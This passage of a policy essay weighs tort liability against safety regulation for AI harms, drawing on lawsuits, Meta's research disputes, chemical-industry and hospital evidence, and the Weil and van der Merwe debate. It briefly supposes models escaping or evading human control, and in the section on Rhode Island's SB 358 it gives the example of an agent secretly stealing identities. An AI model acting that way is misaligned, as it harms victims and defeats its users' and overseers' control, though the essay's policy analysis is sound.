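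People who have suffered harm can also win political support for stricter laws. Megan Garcia and Adam Raine's father testified before a Senate subcommittee in September 2025. Later that month, Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, whose definition of a developer might cover models that nobody has sold. A bill that gained support because of chatbot deaths could therefore help the victims of an escaped model. Other laws, such as California's rules on companion chatbots, are limited largely to the harms that prompted them.

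### Reasons not to look for danger

Lawsuits can also discourage a company from testing what its models can do, since the results can help a plaintiff prove causation or win punitive damages. A company can cite its testing as proof of care, as OpenAI has done, so liability does not always discourage testing. But a company that would release a model regardless of the results is better off not testing it.

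This is one reason Ramakrishnan calls liability alone "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse" as a way of governing advanced AI. The public depends on a few companies to learn whether a model could evade human control or help make a biological weapon, and a test may be the only warning before anyone is injured. Harmful medical advice from a chatbot, by contrast, can be discovered through the injuries it causes.

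The need to prove causation can also give developers a reason to release models in the riskier way, by publishing the weights, even though they then lose control of them. Victims can trace an attack to a model more easily if the attackers used the developer's online service than if they downloaded the weights, so publishing the weights can help a developer avoid lawsuits. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence partly offsets this incentive, because a jury can count the decision to publish the weights against the developer. Under strict liability, that decision would not affect whether the developer owed compensation.

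He also warns that liability could make a developer in financial trouble more reckless. Suppose a company with $5 billion has caused $8 billion of harm and is waiting for the judgment. Releasing a new model quickly has a 20% chance of earning enough to save the company, but might cause another disaster. The owners already expect to lose everything, so a second disaster would cost them nothing more. Economists call this gambling for resurrection. A negligence rule may weaken the temptation, since the company might still win the first case and further recklessness could prejudice the jury.

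In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues thought legislatures could address the problem of missing records by requiring developers to investigate and document risks, or by treating such work as evidence of care. Ramakrishnan now lists several further options:

- A developer that loses a suit would pay extra if it had not discovered and disclosed the harmful incident.
- It would also pay extra if it had not hired independent experts to look for risks of that kind.
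- After a catastrophe, its directors and officers would be personally liable if the company had hired no such experts.
- They could also be personally liable if the company had omitted a safeguard that a comparable developer used and that could plausibly have prevented the catastrophe.

Personal liability would give executives something to lose even if their company were bankrupt. However, all of these penalties depend on somebody winning a lawsuit, so a developer would still pay nothing for an incident that nobody traced to it. Ramakrishnan himself doubts they would be enough. He wants the law to require developers to investigate their risks, and to let officials or independent experts check that they do so before anyone gets hurt. A safe harbour for voluntary reports could help too, but only if companies had findings to report.

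### Evidence from social media, chemicals and hospitals

A dispute over Meta's research on teenagers shows how litigation can affect a technology company's safety work. In *District of Columbia v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), Judge Yvonne Williams of the District's Superior Court examined four internal documents from 2022 and 2023, when Meta was already facing suits over teenagers' mental health. In two of them, researchers passed on lawyers' advice to remove findings about teenagers' vulnerability because government investigators could use those findings. Another document described lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research because of the lawsuits.

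Communications with lawyers are normally confidential, but Williams ordered Meta to hand over the documents. She found probable cause to believe that the company had sought and followed legal advice to obscure its liability, but she did not decide whether it had done so. Meta called the discussions routine and told Bloomberg Law that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed". In July 2026, the District's Court of Appeals refused to overturn the order, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which had supported Meta's request.

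Other judges have been more protective of such advice. In May 2026 a federal magistrate judge held that conversations in which lawyers urged changes to a slide deck were confidential, but ordered Meta to produce the original deck (Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026)). At a federal trial over social media, the plaintiffs planned to call a former Meta researcher to testify that company lawyers had pushed him to change his findings. The Daily Journal reports that the judge would decide one at a time which of those conversations were confidential.

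These disputes are good evidence that lawsuits can lead lawyers to interfere with research, and that further litigation sometimes exposes the interference. They do not show that AI developers behave the same way. OpenAI published its June 2026 finding about biological threats even though it was facing many suits. State disclosure laws may have encouraged that report.

Evidence from the chemical industry is more discouraging. Wagner (2024), in *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, argues that many corporations have delayed or reduced their liability by controlling research into the dangers of their products. Without that research, victims struggle to show what made them ill. Wagner (2004) found that companies with a lot at stake also spend money to discredit public research. Wagner blames regulation as well as tort law, because a company that investigates the harm it causes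 may attract more rules. Tobacco companies funded research denying that smoking causes cancer. A 1998 settlement dissolved three of the industry's research bodies, as *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?* explains.

Hospitals have had a better experience with liability. Many people expected malpractice suits to make doctors hide their mistakes, and Schwartz (2013) tested this view in *A Dose of Reality for Medical Malpractice Reform*. In a summary published by UCLA, Schwartz reports that over 95% of the hospitals studied used information from lawsuits in their safety work, and that staff overwhelmingly found it useful. Hospitals had also become more willing to discuss errors, partly because of laws that required disclosure to patients and kept internal discussions confidential.

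The difference may be that hospital patients usually know who treated them and that something went wrong, while people with cancer may not know that a chemical caused it. Keeping quiet therefore protects a chemical company more than a hospital. Many chatbot cases resemble the hospital cases, since the family can read the conversations. A model's hidden ability to help make a weapon is closer to the chemical cases, which suggests that the disincentive to investigate is strongest for tail risks.

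### Too much caution and too little

Fear of liability can make a developer withhold useful services, such as answers about safe doses of medicine. Withholding those answers may prevent some injuries, but it does nothing to stop someone from stealing the model. Liability could therefore make a company much more cautious with customers without making it any more careful about catastrophes.

Liability can also leave only the most optimistic developers in the market. Suppose five companies could each earn $25 million by releasing the same kind of model. They estimate their expected damages at $10 million, $20 million, $30 million, $40 million and $50 million, and the true figure is $30 million. The two companies with the lowest estimates will release the model, even though the expected damages exceed what they would earn. Van der Merwe and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse, in which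 the highest bidder at an auction tends to have overestimated the prize. They would have regulators require important precautions from every company that develops a sufficiently powerful model, whatever the company thinks of the danger.

Developers may also direct money and staff toward preventing the harms that lead to lawsuits. A bereaved family can identify the chatbot and sue, but someone whose bank password was stolen by a criminal using AI may never know that AI was involved. If the same employees handle both problems, a developer has a reason to assign them to the one that leads to lawsuits.

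### Shavell's four criteria

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984), a general economic analysis, bases the choice between liability and safety regulation on four factors. Liability works better when private parties know more about a danger than officials do, because they can choose their own precautions. Regulation works better when companies could not pay for the harm or could escape a lawsuit. The cost of running each system also matters, since regulators have to supervise companies even when nothing goes wrong, while courts have little work unless someone gets hurt.

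| Criterion | Routine harm | Tail risk |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows more | Usually the developer, which favours liability | The developer knows the model, but officials may know more about weapons and foreign hackers |
| Ability to pay | Usually good at large companies, which favours liability | Poor, which strongly favours regulation |
| Chance of escaping suit | Low for many chatbot injuries, higher for fraud | High if victims cannot trace the model or no court survives, which favours regulation |
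| Administrative cost | Favours liability, since few conversations lead to suits | Favours regulation more than usual, since few developers need supervision |

Routine harms resemble the typical torts that Shavell thinks liability should mainly control, while tail risks are more like the health and environmental hazards he would regulate. Of his criteria, knowledge gives the strongest case for using liability to control tail risks, but that case is weaker if lawsuits discourage developers from learning about these risks.

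The criteria allow liability and regulation to be used together. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, concludes that using both is generally better for society than using either alone. Suppose a regulator cannot tell which of two models is more dangerous and requires both developers to spend $10 million on testing. If one developer knows that another $5 million would prevent $8 million in damages, liability gives it a reason to spend the extra money. The $10 million requirement still provides some protection against a catastrophe whose damages neither developer could pay.

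### Gap-filler or centrepiece

Van der Merwe and colleagues support such a combination. In May 2024 they called tort law's role in governing advanced AI important but "subsidiary" to that of regulation. Tort law would fill the gap until the United States adopted proper regulation, and then support it. If they had to choose between the two, they would probably choose regulation.

Van der Merwe and colleagues still see several reasons to keep liability. Courts can consider new technology case by case, while a regulator's rules fall out of date, and companies may find many courts harder to influence than a single agency. Liability also makes breaking safety rules more expensive, since a violation is strong evidence of negligence, and it can encourage companies to do more than the rules require. But they think courts will struggle with technical questions, partly because many experts have close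 ties to the developers. They also note that judges sometimes limit damages for enormous harms because they consider unlimited liability unfair.

Weil replied in August 2024 that liability should be the centrepiece, because it makes developers bear the risks they impose on others and rewards them for discovering better precautions. Weil also rejects the nuclear industry's mix of strict regulation and capped liability as a model for AI, because engineers know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but nobody knows how to do that for AI of any level of ability.

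The two sides agree more about what the law should contain than their labels suggest. Weil would have legislatures announce the liability rules in advance rather than wait for judges. He would also require developers to carry more insurance for models with more dangerous abilities. A developer that could neither buy a policy nor raise enough money to cover the risk itself could not deploy its model. Weil admits that this is a hybrid of liability and prior regulation. It would resemble a licensing system in which insurers or investors, rather than officials, decided whether a developer could deploy.

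In 2025 Weil added that liability works even when people disagree about how dangerous AI is. Legislators have to agree on a risk before they can write sensible rules, whereas a court can wait and measure the injury. This is a good argument for ordinary compensation but a weaker one for catastrophes, because courts would have to estimate the risk to set Weil's punitive damages, and expert witnesses would then have the same disagreement.

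Weil also helped design SB 358, a Rhode Island bill that would cover cases such as a user telling an AI agent to start a profitable business and the agent secretly stealing identities instead. The developer would be liable, without proof of carelessness, if the victim showed that the same conduct by a person would have been a tort, and that neither the user nor any company that had adapted the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. This would solve a problem with routine harms, but an identity theft claim would not make the developer pay for the risk of a pandemic.

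Ramakrishnan has moved further towards regulation since 2024. He still defends negligence as the best basis for tort suits, but he now doubts that any change to liability law could adequately correct its perverse incentives.

### What Weil concedes

Weil accepts that liability cannot get developers to do enough shared safety research. Because competitors can copy the results, each developer would rather wait for someone else to do the work, even if they all expect to pay for their own accidents. Weil suggests supporting this research with prizes, subsidies and philanthropy.

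Tort liability also doesn't cover diffuse harms. If AI-generated misinformation influences an election, no voter has an injury that a court would compensate. Long chains of events create a similar difficulty. In Weil's example, Meta publishes a model that helps other companies catch up with the leading labs. One of the leading labs then carelessly rushes out a product that injures someone. The victim might sue that lab, but could not plausibly sue Meta for increasing the competitive pressure.

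Governments are also hard to deter through liability. The law often shields them from suits, and officials care more about political support than about damages that taxpayers would pay. If a government took over the leading AI companies, liability would lose most of its influence over them. Liability would also do little to restrain officials who used a private company's models.

A developer could also move to a country with weaker rules. Victims elsewhere could still sue in their own countries, but the developer might have no assets there to collect, so Weil proposes treaties under which countries would enforce each other's judgments. Tran (2026) points out in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that even small cases can cross borders. For example, a company in Southeast Asia might build a medical chatbot on an American open model. A patient harmed by the chatbot could probably sue the local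 company, but the American developer's responsibility would be unclear.

These concessions matter more for catastrophic risk. Most families suing over a chatbot do not need a treaty or a research subsidy, but theft by foreign governments, races between developers and a shortage of safety research are among the main reasons people fear a catastrophe. Weil's description of liability as a centrepiece is therefore more convincing for routine harms than for catastrophic ones.

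### Different rules for different harms

Abraham and Sharkey would apply different liability rules, from negligence to special legislation, to AI in different settings. They see no need for one rule for all AI, and they think it would usually be unworkable to treat every system as a product, treat every system as a service, or give every system an immunity like Section 230.

Like Ramakrishnan, they think courts can judge whether a company behaved reasonably without knowing what happens inside a model. They think the same about whether a design was defective or a statement was defamatory.

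Sorting harms by use and type also has an advantage over sorting them by size, because nobody knows how large an accident will be until it happens. A law that changes the rule at a fixed number of deaths creates a sudden drop in liability like the one Illinois considered. A legislature could instead set special rules for dangerous activities, such as storing the weights of a model that can help make biological weapons. Those rules would apply before anyone knew how many people a mistake would kill.

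Some rules that suit routine harms would fail for catastrophes. Logue's compensation scheme for physical injuries assumes that the remaining risk is insurable and that accidents are independent of one another. A pandemic would violate both assumptions. Since the scheme would also replace state tort claims, a legislature that adopted it would need another way to deter the largest disasters.

Under a divided system, one developer could face product liability for its companion chatbot, negligence liability for how it guards its model weights, and liability under a special statute for its most dangerous experiments. Abraham and Sharkey think it is an open question whether tort law can manage such variety, because judges have spent centuries moving towards more uniform standards of care.
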